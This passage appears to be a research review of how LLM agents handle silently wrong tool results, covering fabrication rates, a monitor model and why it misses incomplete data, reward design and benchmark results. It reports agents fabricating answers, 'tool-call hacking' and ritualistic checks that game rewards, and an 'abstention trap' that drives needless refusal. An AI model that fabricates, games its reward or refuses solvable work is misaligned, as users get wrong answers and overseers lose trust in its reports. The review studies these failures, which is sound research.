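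Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data when it first sees it and bases its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Retrying would have returned the same damaged data, so a low number of retries isn't itself a mistake. The agent needed to use another source, and the researchers had included one in every task.

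Agents fabricated less when they reasoned in writing between actions. When the researchers removed this reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with incomplete data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so reasoning mainly helped agents avoid asserting a wrong answer when they couldn't find the right one.

The study also tested a monitor, a second and stronger model that watches the agent. Once an error appears, the monitor can advise the agent after each step. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code searches the tool results for the values in that answer and recalculates simple totals. The monitor raised the share of runs with correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

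With incomplete data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of these 324 runs because no error appeared to trigger it. The final check was also poorly suited to this problem. The agent's total of 32,000 is correct for the rows it received, so recalculating the total from those rows confirms the wrong answer.

### How far instructions go

Special training would be unnecessary if an instruction could make agents check their tools. The table shows conflicting evidence on whether instructions work. It covers only silent faults, and the measures differ from row to row.

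| Instruction | Fault | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze's hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Obvious, clears on retry | Recovery | 8% | 55% |
| ToolMaze's hint, MiniMax-M2.7 | Obvious, clears on retry | Recovery | 11% | 10% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls, six models | Plausible wrong search answer | Adoption | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| The same | Wrong number from code | Adoption | 40.2% | 30.4% |
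| Never fabricate, report missing data, four agents | Incomplete data | Fabrication | 38% | 40% |
| Check each result briefly, two Claude models | Altered or missing value | Noticing | 60.6% | 59.6% |

The results disagree partly because the instructions differ. In its hint, ToolMaze tells the agent that tools may return unexpected data, lists what to look at (missing fields, unreasonable values, wrong types), and explains when to stop and report a failure. Under the instruction Kraishan tested (last row), the agent only has to answer whether each result is what it expected, and it has little reason to say no when an altered value looks normal.

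The faults differ too. The hint worked best on errors that common sense can expose and a second call removes. An instruction to verify through more tool calls could do little for search agents, because every search supported the wrong answer. It helped more with the code executor, where an agent could also do the calculation itself. These trials therefore provide little evidence of how well the "verify" instruction would work if a second source held the correct value. The instruction also did no measurable harm when the tools were right, and accuracy with correct search results stayed at 94.2%.

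Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. With the "verify" instruction, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong numbers from code fell by 29.1 percentage points, but its adoption of wrong search answers didn't fall. Gemma-4-31B's adoption rate hardly changed with any of the three tools. In ToolMaze, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 47 points and MiniMax-M2.7 lost one. A developer can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

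Kraishan suggests that the 2024 warning worked and the later instruction failed because the models were checking results in different settings. Sun and colleagues' models looked at one calculation at a time, whereas Kraishan's agents had to spot an error while carrying out a longer plan. But Kraishan tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning, so the trial can't show that such instructions generally fail.

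Telling agents that a source is unreliable has also helped only modestly. Yang and colleagues attached a reliability label to the wrong search results and instructed six models to consider it. The models still adopted 70.3% of the wrong answers when the label was "Low", compared with 74.9% when it was "High" and 75.4% with no label.

Few of these trials measured the downsides of caution. Zhu and colleagues describe using their hint only in runs with faults, so its gains don't show whether it would also lead agents to reject good results or repeat calls that had worked. The honesty instruction clearly helped with obvious faults, cutting fabrication from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file. It had no such effect with incomplete data, presumably because an agent that believes its data is complete sees no problem to report.

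### What training would have to change

These results suggest that agents sometimes fail to notice a wrong result and sometimes notice it but fail to act. Which weakness matters more depends on the fault and the model. In the arithmetic tests, the Qwen models often noticed the conflict and even had the right number, so more practice at spotting errors would do little for them. They would have to learn to act on a doubt by trusting their own calculation, running a program with a known answer, or at least telling the user.

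To catch incomplete data, however, an agent would have to learn to look for evidence before anything seems wrong, for example by requesting the number of rows and comparing it with what it received. A table with half its rows missing can look ordinary, so the agent doesn't suspect a problem. Rewarding honesty wouldn't be enough, just as the honesty instruction wasn't, because an honest agent can still fail to notice that rows are missing.

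The effect of a hint gives some indication of whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't use it. A few lines of text raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate on ToolMaze's silent faults from 8% to 55%, so it could already recognize and handle many of them. Training would mainly have to get such a model to use this skill routinely without a hint. MiniMax-M2.7 may lack the skill, or it may not follow the hint. Asking it to accept or reject single results, as Sun and colleagues did with the calculator, would help distinguish these explanations.

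Training on the outcome alone could fail to distinguish agents that notice a wrong result from those that don't. Suppose one agent questions a wrong total but uses it anyway, while another never questions it. Both give the wrong refund and receive a reward of 0, so an update that compares rollouts would discourage the first agent's doubts as much as the second agent's carelessness. An agent is rewarded for noticing an error only if it also does something useful about it. This may be one reason Yang and colleagues' attempts to train models to resist wrong search results, including one that rewarded correct answers, brought only limited gains.

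## What makes checking worth learning: reward, fault rate and exploration

An outcome reward encourages a check only when the check changes the task's outcome. Most checks don't, because most tool results are correct, and checking uses extra steps, which many training rewards penalize. An agent will therefore learn to check only if checking increases its reward on average, and only if it tries checking often enough for training to reinforce it.

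### When a check pays

Suppose a tool result is wrong with probability *q*, the fault rate. A check catches the fault and leads to the right answer with probability *d*, which rescues a reward of *V*. The check costs *c*. If the result is correct, the check raises a false alarm with probability *f*, which costs *L*. On average, the check pays if

*q* × *d* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *L*

The reward in *Bench2Robust*, which trains customer-service agents with faulty tools, puts numbers on most of these quantities. For an attempt of *n* steps, it is

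- task completed: *R* = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − 12)) × *rep*
- task failed: *R* = 0.3 × (required actions the agent matched ÷ all required actions) × *rep*

The first twelve steps carry no penalty, and each later step lowers a full reward of 1 by 0.02. A failed task earns at most 0.3. The factor *rep* is normally 1, but it falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it does so four times.

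As an illustration, take an agent that has used twelve steps and is about to pay a refund. If the price it read is wrong, the task fails and earns 0.3. One more lookup would catch 80% of wrong prices and never raise a false alarm. The expected rewards are

- without the check: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.3
- with the check: (1 − *q*) × 0.98 + *q* × (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.3)

The check adds 0.564*q* − 0.02 to the reward, so it increases the reward only when the fault rate *q* is above about 3.5%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

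| Change to the illustration | Fault rate above which the check pays |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| The check takes two steps | 7.0% |
| The check catches only 40% of faults | 6.8% |
| 5% of correct results raise a false alarm that makes the task fail | 9.0% |
| The check is the third identical call | 81% |
| The agent still has free steps left | Any rate above zero |

A modest rate of false alarms matters more here than the penalty for the extra step. The penalty-free steps also matter. The untrained 4-billion-parameter agent in *Bench2Robust* averaged 11.9 steps when its tools worked, so it would have incurred no penalty for many of its checks.

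*Bench2Robust* silently corrupts about 14% of tool results, well above the break-even rate in most rows. Its reward should therefore favor checking, but perhaps mainly the kind that repeats a call. The emulator draws a new fault, or none, for each call, so a second identical call usually returns the true value.

### Why stakes and doubt should matter

If the reward is 1 for every completed task, a wrong refund of $5 is penalized as much as one of $5,000. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a sensible agent would treat the two differently. Depending on how much harm a wrong action would do, the best choice can be to act at once, to check first, or to decline without checking. The paper is about facts that an agent remembers from earlier sessions, but its argument applies equally to a tool result that may be stale.

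Suppose, for illustration, that an order record is wrong 5% of the time. A check costs $1 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and holding the refund for a person to review costs $10. If paying on a wrong record would lose *θ* dollars, the expected costs are

- pay at once: 0.05*θ*
- check, then pay or hold according to the verdict: 2.4 + 0.005*θ*
- hold at once: 10

The agent should pay the refund at once if the possible loss is below about $53, check first if it is between $53 and $1,520, and hold the refund without checking if it is higher. Because the check is imperfect, some risk remains even when it finds no problem, and above $1,520 that risk is too large for the check to be worth making.

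A check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Wang and colleagues built a program that applies this reasoning before each consequential action. It spent 38% less on checks than a program that checked everything, and the agent completed almost as many tasks (73.9% compared with 74.6%). It also let fewer proposed actions go ahead (44% compared with 63%). In coding, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that scoring five candidate actions at every step raised the share of solved tasks only from 75.5% to 76.0%, at 2.32 times the cost.

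Both results come from software around the agent, so they don't show that training can teach a model to be selective. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested that directly. Its agent, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, had to read a data file whose format it couldn't see. It could test one feature of the format, or guess the format and run its code. Each test or run reduced the final reward by an amount that varied between tasks. File names hinted at the format, and the most likely value of each feature was correct about 67% of the time.

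After training with GRPO, the agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when testing carried a larger penalty than running the code. It became selective about testing when the prompt included probabilities estimated by a separate small model. Average reward rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268. The untrained model could use probabilities but had trouble estimating them. In a simpler puzzle, it chose optimally in 94% of cases when it was given the probabilities and in 23% when it wasn't.

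An agent trained on tool faults probably faces the same difficulty, because it can't tell from an ordinary order record how often such records are wrong. Telling it how reliable each tool has been might help, although labeling search results as unreliable has had only modest effects on untrained agents.

### Fault rates in training and in use

Low fault rates give the agent little to learn from. If 1% of rollouts contain a fault and the agent checks in 2% of those, only one rollout in 5,000 contains a check that could catch something. At a fault rate of 50%, one in 100 does. This is a good reason to plant faults far more often than they occur in real services.

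But checking that raises reward in training can be wasteful in use if faults are rarer there. In the refund illustration, checking raises the reward per task by about 0.06 at a fault rate of 14% and lowers it by about 0.014 at 1%. The developer could offset the extra faults in training by increasing the penalty for each check. The penalty would need to scale with the odds of a fault, *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), which are about 16 times higher at 14% than at 1%. A penalty of 0.02 at 14% therefore teaches roughly the same caution as a penalty of 0.0012 at 1%.

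Applying the same penalty to every check teaches the agent only how often to check. To teach it when to check, the developer needs to plant more faults in results with a visible cue for doubt, such as an old update time, and penalize mistakes more when the refund is large. Many correct results should also have the cue, or the agent will learn to reject results with the cue without checking them.

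GRPO can change these calculations because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose eight rollouts of a fault-free task all succeed, and one includes an extra check that lowers its reward by 0.02. The standard deviation is tiny, so that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. In a group where every rollout receives a wrong price and only the one that checks succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. GRPO penalizes a loss of 0.02 as strongly as it rewards a gain of 0.68. If every group looked like one of these, a check that catches 80% of faults would be worthwhile only above a fault rate of about 56%, compared with 3.5% in the earlier calculation. Groups usually contain failures for other reasons too, which weakens the effect.

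One way to avoid this is to put clean and corrupted rollouts of the same task in one group. *Bench2Robust* uses eight of each and compares all sixteen, so a small loss of reward stays small relative to a large gain. It also discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.01, which would remove the fault-free group in the illustration (0.0066).

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the opposite arrangement in NoisyAgent, the training method in *Learning to Act under Noise*. Each task has 64 rollouts, at most half of them corrupted by faults or a difficult user, and the method compares each rollout only with others of the same kind, clean or corrupted. This prevents an agent from getting a low score just because it met a fault, but it would magnify small per-step penalties if a developer added them. Training starts without faults and adds more, and harder ones, once the success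 rates with and without them differ by less than 5 percentage points. In their tests, corrupting every rollout gave worse results than corrupting none.

### How training finds its first checks

However well a check pays, a group provides no training signal if every rollout in it adopts the wrong value and gets the same reward. If each rollout checks with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one check with probability

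1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>

The table assumes, as an illustration, that 2% of rollouts check.

| Rollouts that meet the fault | Chance that at least one checks | Training design with this number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | Yang and colleagues |
| 8 | 15% | *Bench2Robust*, corrupted half |
| 32 | 48% | NoisyAgent, corrupted half at its largest |
| 64 | 73% | NoisyAgent, if it corrupted every rollout |

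A check also has to succeed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both successes and failures as 1 − *s*<sup>*G*</sup> − (1 − *s*)<sup>*G*</sup>, where *s* is the success rate and *G* is the group size. If checks catch 80% of faults and no task succeeds any other way, *s* is 1.6%. The probability is then 12% for a group of 8 and 64% for a group of 64. For small *s*, it is close to *G* × *s*, and *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that training stalls when *G* × *s* is far below 1 on most tasks.

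Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a check, because 64 rollouts contain the same expected number of checks whether they belong to one task or eight. Partial credit gives failed rollouts different rewards, and without it 38% of the training tasks in *Bench2Robust* would have had no variation in reward. But those rewards depend on how many required actions the agent matched, so a failed rollout with a check won't necessarily score higher than one without.

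Training does not reliably make agents check more often. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the number of different verification commands coding agents used per rollout rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 later on. But in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), an agent that also learned to repair code ran fewer tests as training went on, despite having a testing tool and reminders to use it.

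### Giving the agent examples and hints

Demonstrations show the agent what to do, so training doesn't have to wait for a lucky rollout. *ReGRPO* (2026) notes that ordinary demonstrations rarely include recovery, so it builds examples that contain a failed action, the tool's reply, a reflection on what went wrong and a corrected action. After training, however, the agent reflects and corrects itself only when it sees evidence of failure, which a silent fault doesn't provide.

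Yang and colleagues trained on demonstrations with silent faults, using 258 successful runs by Qwen3-30B. In 64 of these runs, the model had resisted a corrupted search result. They used the same runs to train two models from other developers. Training on such resistance can teach the wrong lesson, because an agent may resist a wrong result just by trusting its memory. A model that copies this behavior might also reject correct results, especially if its own memory is less reliable.

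A preference pair shows the model two continuations and trains it to favor one. Yang and colleagues used 327 pairs in which the two continuations were identical up to the corrupted result, then one resisted it and the other adopted it. This isolates how the agent responds to the corrupted result, but no pair contains a result the agent should accept. A developer would probably also need matching pairs with correct results, in which the preferred continuation uses the tool's value.

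Hints in the prompt make checks more likely while still leaving the agent to produce its own rollouts. During training, *Bench2Robust* adds a list of alternative tools, estimates of how often tasks recover from each kind of error, and an instruction to confirm every required field from actual tool replies before doing anything irreversible. The risk is that the agent comes to depend on the hints.

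*Training the Whole Agent* illustrates this with two kinds of hint for repairing code. One nearly gave the answer and named the code to change. The other explained when and why a repair strategy applies but left the agent to find the place and write the fix. Tested without hints after training, agents given near-answers solved an average of 32.7% of tasks across three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for agents trained without hints and 38.3% for those given explanations. The near-answers had raised success during training, but they let the agent skip locating the problem. For a planted price error, a near-answer would be "the price is 25". A safer hint would explain that order records can be out of date and that invoices come from a different source.

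A stronger model can also step in when every rollout fails. In *VH-GPO* (2026), a "teacher" takes over partway through a failed attempt, makes a short recovery and hands the task back to the agent to finish. For silent faults, this works only if the teacher detects the wrong value, which large commercial models often fail to do.

### Rewarding the check itself

A developer could reward checking directly, instead of only when it makes the task succeed. The table gives illustrative rewards for a task in which the order record shows 52 for an item that cost 25, the error persists, and the invoice is correct.

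| What the agent does | Outcome only | Outcome plus 0.2 for any check | 1 if right, 0 for holding, −1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds 52 without checking | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Repeats the lookup, then refunds 52 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Reads the invoice and refunds 25 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Holds the refund at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the invoice earns the highest reward under every design, but early in training perhaps no rollout does so. If one rollout in eight repeats the lookup and the others don't check, the bonus gives that useless repeat an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real success would get.

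Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, warn that rewarding an agent for intermediate steps can lead to "ritualistic behaviors." For example, a coding agent that is supposed to fix and retest its work repeatedly can run the same test several times to satisfy the model that judges it. They therefore gave individual tool calls only penalties, for patterns such as consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing, so an agent can't collect reward by making more calls. They also capped the reward for each stage of the work at half the reward for the final outcome.

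*Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a similar problem, "tool-call hacking", in which an agent makes tool calls that satisfy the reward but doesn't use the results in its reasoning or answer. This suggests testing for empty checks by changing the invoice total and seeing whether the refund changes.

Discouraging unnecessary calls can leave a model making too few. In *S1-VL* (2026), a model that reasons about images stopped using tools altogether when it was rewarded for using few of them. *S1-VL* corrected this with a bonus for making at least one call, but that kind of bonus can encourage a model to make calls only to earn it.

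A more careful design rewards only necessary checks. *LocalAgent* (2026), which trains a model to verify visual details, first tests whether the model can answer each training question with and without the verification tool. During training, the model then gets a bonus for a valid call on questions where it needs the tool and a small penalty for a call where it doesn't. With planted faults, the emulator's log shows which results need checking. But the agent can't see the log, so the fault rate still matters. With a bonus of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.02, for example, checking a result with no visible sign of a fault raises the expected reward only if more than about 9% of such results are wrong.

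A developer could also reward the agent for correctly judging how likely a result is to be wrong, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents state what they believe before each action. Adding a reward for accurate beliefs to one training method left accuracy about the same on one benchmark and lowered it on two others, in one case from 55.5% to 45.8%. With another method, a similar reward raised accuracy in eight of nine settings. Rewarding the stated belief alone did not teach agents when to keep gathering information and when to answer.

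### Rewarding a justified refusal

The scheme in the table's last column gives some credit for holding a refund when no source can settle whether to issue it, whereas an outcome reward gives none. *TIAR* (2026) shows that under this scheme, declining to answer has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

An agent that hasn't yet learned to check is unlikely to succeed even on tasks it could solve. If six of eight rollouts refund the wrong amount and the other two immediately hold the refund, those two get an advantage of +1.73, although reading the invoice would have solved the task. *KARL* (2026) describes this "abstention trap" in question answering. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and refusals push the model toward refusing, and once every rollout refuses, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops. *TIAR* proposes a reward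 for refusing that depends on how often attempts succeed, but that reward is highest when every attempt fails, which is the situation before an agent has discovered checking.

Carefully tuning the reward for refusing may not help much. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied this reward while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1. At −1, the models answered nearly every question. Raising it slightly to −0.9 caused an abrupt drop in how many they answered, and raising it further produced no steady progression.

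A developer who plants the faults knows which tasks the agent can solve, and can use that knowledge to limit this reward. It could go only to agents that hold the refund after consulting the relevant sources, in cases where no available source would settle the amount. *Bench2Robust* omits this reward to avoid encouraging agents to stop too soon. An agent that correctly escalates a blocked task in *Bench2Robust* therefore earns at most partial credit for the steps it completed.

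## Results of training on mixtures of errors and wrong results

Several teams have trained agents with tools that sometimes return an error message and sometimes a believable wrong result. After training, the agents complete more tasks when tools are faulty, and about as many or slightly more when tools work. Whether they check tool results is much less clear, because most of the published figures combine both kinds of fault and count only completed tasks. An agent could score better on these measures just by not giving up after an error message.

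### Three training runs

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan used such training for a model with 560 billion parameters. The model practiced in thousands of simulated environments. Some tools failed outright or returned inconsistent or incomplete results, and some simulated users were vague or unpredictable. The team calls these difficulties "noise". It started with mild noise and increased it as the model learned to handle it.

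NoisyAgent, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, applies a similar recipe to the much smaller Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites some tool results. It can replace a result with an error, cut it short, add wrong or inconsistent information, or pad it with useless detail. It can also make the simulated user ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. Chen and colleagues don't report how often each kind of noise occurred. They give the number of rollouts per task as 64 in the main text but 32 in the appendix, so each group contained at most 32 or 16 noisy rollouts.

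In *Bench2Robust*, which Amazon researchers published in August 2026, six loud faults affect 26% of tool calls and three silent ones affect 14%. The silent faults empty important fields, revert a status to an earlier one (such as "pending" for a delivered order), or change numbers by 10% to 25%. In the researchers' own comparison with nine other projects, only *Bench2Robust* includes stale results.

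### Gains with and without noise

The main test of NoisyAgent is *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds noise to two sets of simulated tasks. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, covers retail, airline and telecom customer service, and VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. The table gives simple averages of the success rates in these six areas. The agents in the "ordinary training" rows were trained without noise, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that NoisyAgent also uses.

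| Agent | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Much of the improvement under noise came from ordinary training, without noise. For the smaller model, ordinary training raised the score under noise by about 7 points, and NoisyAgent raised it by nearly 4 more. NoisyAgent also beat ordinary training when there was no noise, by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. Some of its advantage under noise may therefore reflect better general ability rather than better handling of faults.

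Meituan's large model shows a similar pattern. Adding noise to its training raised its success rate from 13.3% to 20.5% on a noisy version of VitaBench and from 62.2% to 67.1% on a noisy version of τ²-bench. On the versions without noise, the gains were 0.7 and 1.1 points. The trained model's success rate on τ²-bench was still about 21 points lower with noise than without it.

Two features of the LongCat recipe could encourage checking. The team relaxed the penalties for long runs, which reduces the penalty for an extra lookup, and when progress stalled, it trained the model to judge its own rollouts. But judging a finished rollout is different from questioning a tool result before using it. The comparison also tests only the effect of the noise, not of these two features, and its results don't distinguish between kinds of fault.

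These results are not fully independent, because NoisyAgent and AgentNoiseBench share several researchers and both involve Meituan. The test also uses nearly the same kinds of noise as the training, so a higher score doesn't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar fault.

The training and test tasks may also overlap. Chen and colleagues describe synthetic training tasks in their main text, but their appendix lists τ²-bench and VitaBench as the source. Their retail percentages are consistent with testing on the full τ²-bench set of 114 tasks. If they trained on the original tasks, they tested the agents partly on tasks the agents had already practiced. That would make all the trained agents look better than they would on new tasks, but the comparison between training methods would still be fair because the agents with ordinary training had the same advantage.

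### Which faults lower the score

A mixed test gives little evidence about silent faults if loud ones cause most of the failures. Wang and colleagues report separate results for each kind of tool noise, but only for models not trained on noise. A language model writes the noise from a prompt they tuned to harm a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. In one example, the true flight record shows an economy ticket with one suitcase. The version with wrong values shows first class and three suitcases. The misleading version keeps the correct number of suitcases but adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free.

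The table averages the success rates of the 16 models that appear in both the retail and the airline results.

| Tool results | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Error instead of a result | 31.7% | 57.6% |
| Missing data | 38.8% | 54.6% |
| Wrong values | 47.7% | 71.4% |
| Misleading content | 51.9% | 57.6% |
| Useless extra detail | 64.8% | 56.8% |

In retail tasks, outright errors lowered scores the most, so an agent that learned only to retry would gain a lot. Wrong values lowered scores by 24 points in retail but by less than 1 point in the airline tasks, so an agent had almost nothing to gain by catching them there. Perhaps the altered airline values rarely affected the actions that the test grades.

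Yet with the larger model, NoisyAgent's biggest gain over ordinary training, 7 points, was on those tasks. Catching wrong values probably explains little of that gain. It could come from better handling of errors, missing data, misleading notes or difficult users. Chen and colleagues don't split their results by kind of fault, or even between tool noise and user noise.

### Fewer calls and more finished tasks

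Chen and colleagues also counted the tool calls that Qwen3-8B agents made in the retail tasks. With noise, the model made 13.9 per task before training, 13.7 after ordinary training and 11.4 after NoisyAgent's training. The drop is not evidence that the agent learned to check results by repeating calls or consulting more sources.

The results without noise also suggest that NoisyAgent's agent did not learn to check believable results with further calls. A silent fault looks like a normal result, so an agent that makes such checks should make some of them even when the tools are working. Without noise, NoisyAgent's agent made slightly fewer calls after training than before, 6.7 compared with 7.1.

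An agent can check some results without another tool call, such as by adding up the prices in an order. Under noise, NoisyAgent's agent wrote about twice as much output as the untrained model (4,248 tokens compared with 2,014), and Chen and colleagues suggest that its replies were more explicit and detailed. Some of that text could contain checks, but the length of its reasoning hardly changed, and nobody counted how often it noticed or used a wrong value.

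The best clue to what improved comes from 23 retail tasks that NoisyAgent's agent completed under noise and the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model gathered all the information it needed but never carried out the final action. In one, a customer asked to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. The tools produced occasional errors and corrupted fields, but the untrained model found the right items and got the customer's confirmation. It then recommended desk lamps and discussed student discounts, and never processed the return. The trained agent processed both returns as soon as the customer confirmed.

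In these cases, the noise hadn't misled the untrained model about the order. The model had worked out what to do but then lost track of the task. Learning to stay on task is useful, but it is a different skill from cross-checking tool results.

### Retrying, switching and stopping

Random faults make it hard to tell good recovery from luck. An agent that repeats every call looks capable if the fault happens to clear, while one that makes a sensible choice can still fail. *Bench2Robust* therefore puts each run in one of three scenarios:

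- Retry: the usual tools stay available, so the agent can recover from a random fault by trying again.
- Switch: one tool stays blocked throughout the run, and the agent has to use an equivalent one.
- Impossible: every route to the goal is blocked, and the agent should pass the task to a person.

Random faults occur in all three scenarios, up to five per run and no more than two in a row from the same tool. Training starts with only the first scenario and ends with a mixture of 30% retry, 45% switch and 25% impossible.

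This design is better for loud faults than for silent ones. A blocked tool always returns a message that it is blocked, so an agent can learn to switch tools just by responding to these messages. Silent faults never last, so repeating the call usually returns the true value. No scenario contains a lasting wrong value that an agent could detect only by checking a second source.

The simulated errors are also simpler than real ones. When a simulated call times out, the action never takes effect, so trying again is always safe. With a real payment system, an agent that retries after a timeout could pay a customer twice.

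*Bench2Robust* adds hints to the agent's prompt in a recovery text called Bayesian Tool Memory. For each tool and type of error, it estimates the chance that a run still succeeds after the error as *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), where *α* rises with each run that recovered and *β* with each that didn't. Its rules include retrying a failed tool at least once and checking the reply after any change.

The table shows how Qwen3-4B did on 402 retail tasks that were not used for training. For the last column, the model also had five extra tools that offer other ways to look up the same information.

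| Agent | No faults | Faults | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with the recovery text | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, without the recovery text | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with the recovery text | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised success under faults by 6.3 points, or 6.9 with the extra tools. The agent had the recovery text during training but not in this test, so it had learned something it could use without the text. Giving the text to the untrained agent raised success by 16.8 points, far more than training did.

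Part of the recovery text's benefit may not carry over to real use. The researchers updated the estimates after each test run according to whether it had succeeded, but a deployed agent often can't know this, especially after a silent fault. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the untrained agent completed 23.2% without the text, 37.8% with the text but no updates, and 41.6% with both, so most of the benefit remains without the updates.

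The 6.3-point gain is larger than the variation between test runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points over five repeats. But *Bench2Robust* reports only one training run per model, and a second run might have produced a better or worse agent. Qwen3-8B gained 4.1 points from training without the text, or 2.8 with the extra tools.

Little of the improvement carried over to other settings. Without the recovery text, the retail-trained agent scored 2.7 points higher than the untrained one on airline tasks and 1.5 points higher on a general test of tool use. On telecom tasks, the difference was within the test's noise.

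### An unclear baseline

*Bench2Robust* also compares its full method with ordinary reinforcement learning ("vanilla GRPO"). Under faults, the agent trained with this baseline completed 23.0% of the full set of tasks, compared with 23.2% for the untrained agent and 45.9% for the agent trained with the full method. The paper and its appendix do not specify whether the baseline agent encountered any faults in training.

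The comparison is hard to interpret for a developer deciding whether to plant faults, because it's unclear whether the baseline trained with them. If the baseline trained only with working tools, the result shows that ordinary practice doesn't prepare an agent for faults. If it trained with the same faults, the result shows that exposure to faults isn't enough and that the agent also needs the recovery text or the graded scenarios.

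The baseline may also have learned little from its training. Its success rate without faults was 64.9%, slightly below the untrained agent's 65.3%. In NoisyAgent's experiments, by contrast, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on noise-free retail tasks from 35% to 46% and helped under noise too. The full method also had the recovery text during the test, while the baseline didn't, so the 23-point gap between them is not due to training alone.

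### Results for each silent fault

Of the three runs, only *Bench2Robust* reports results by type of fault. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B completed the task in the setting without extra tools.

| Fault | Share of calls | Untrained | With the recovery text | With the text and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 6% | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Too many requests | 5% | 15.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% |
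| Server error | 5% | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Garbled reply | 4% | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Access refused | 3% | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Field names rejected | 3% | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Silent: empty fields | 5% | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Silent: outdated status | 4% | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Silent: wrong numbers | 5% | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

For the three silent faults, training was associated with gains of 4.5 points for empty fields, 5.4 for an outdated status and 10.5 for wrong numbers. The gain for wrong numbers is the study's most encouraging sign that such training teaches agents to doubt a believable result, but nearly half of it makes up for harm done by the recovery text, which had lowered success with wrong numbers by 4.6 points. The trained agent with the text did 6 points better than the untrained agent without it.

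*Bench2Robust* doesn't explain why the text hurt. One possible cause is the text's rule that the agent must confirm every required field from actual tool responses. That rule helps when a field is missing, but it could also make the agent more willing to accept a wrong number because a tool supplied it. Runs with the text were also longer, averaging 12.8 steps instead of 10.3, which gave faults more chances to occur.

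A more serious difficulty is that most runs probably contain several faults. With ten tool calls and a 40% fault rate, a run has nearly four faults on average, even with the limit of five. If one is silent, there is about a 93% chance (1 − 0.74<sup>9</sup>, ignoring the limits) that at least one of the other nine calls returns a loud fault. *Bench2Robust* doesn't say how it classifies such runs. If a run counts toward every fault it contains, which seems likely, the rows for silent faults also measure how well the agent copes with timeouts and server errors. Better handling of loud faults would then raise the figures in every row of the table.

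There is again no sign of routine checking in the number of steps. When the tools worked, the agent with the recovery text averaged 12.2 steps before training and 12.3 after. With faults, the average rose from 12.8 to 13.4, but with the extra tools available it fell from 12.5 to 11.7. The reward penalized every step after the twelfth, which discouraged additional calls.

Both runs that *Bench2Robust* describes in detail involve error messages. In one, the trained agent received a "too many requests" error, repeated the call and completed all three customer requests. In the other, a lookup rejected a field name, and the agent gathered what it needed from three other tools. The untrained agent gave up on both tasks after an error and transferred the customer to a person. The trained agent persisted and changed tools sensibly, but in both runs it had already received an error message showing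 that something had gone wrong.

The trained agents may still be doing some real cross-checking. The researchers could test this by comparing the adoption rates of trained and untrained agents on tasks where all the faults are silent and some are persistent.

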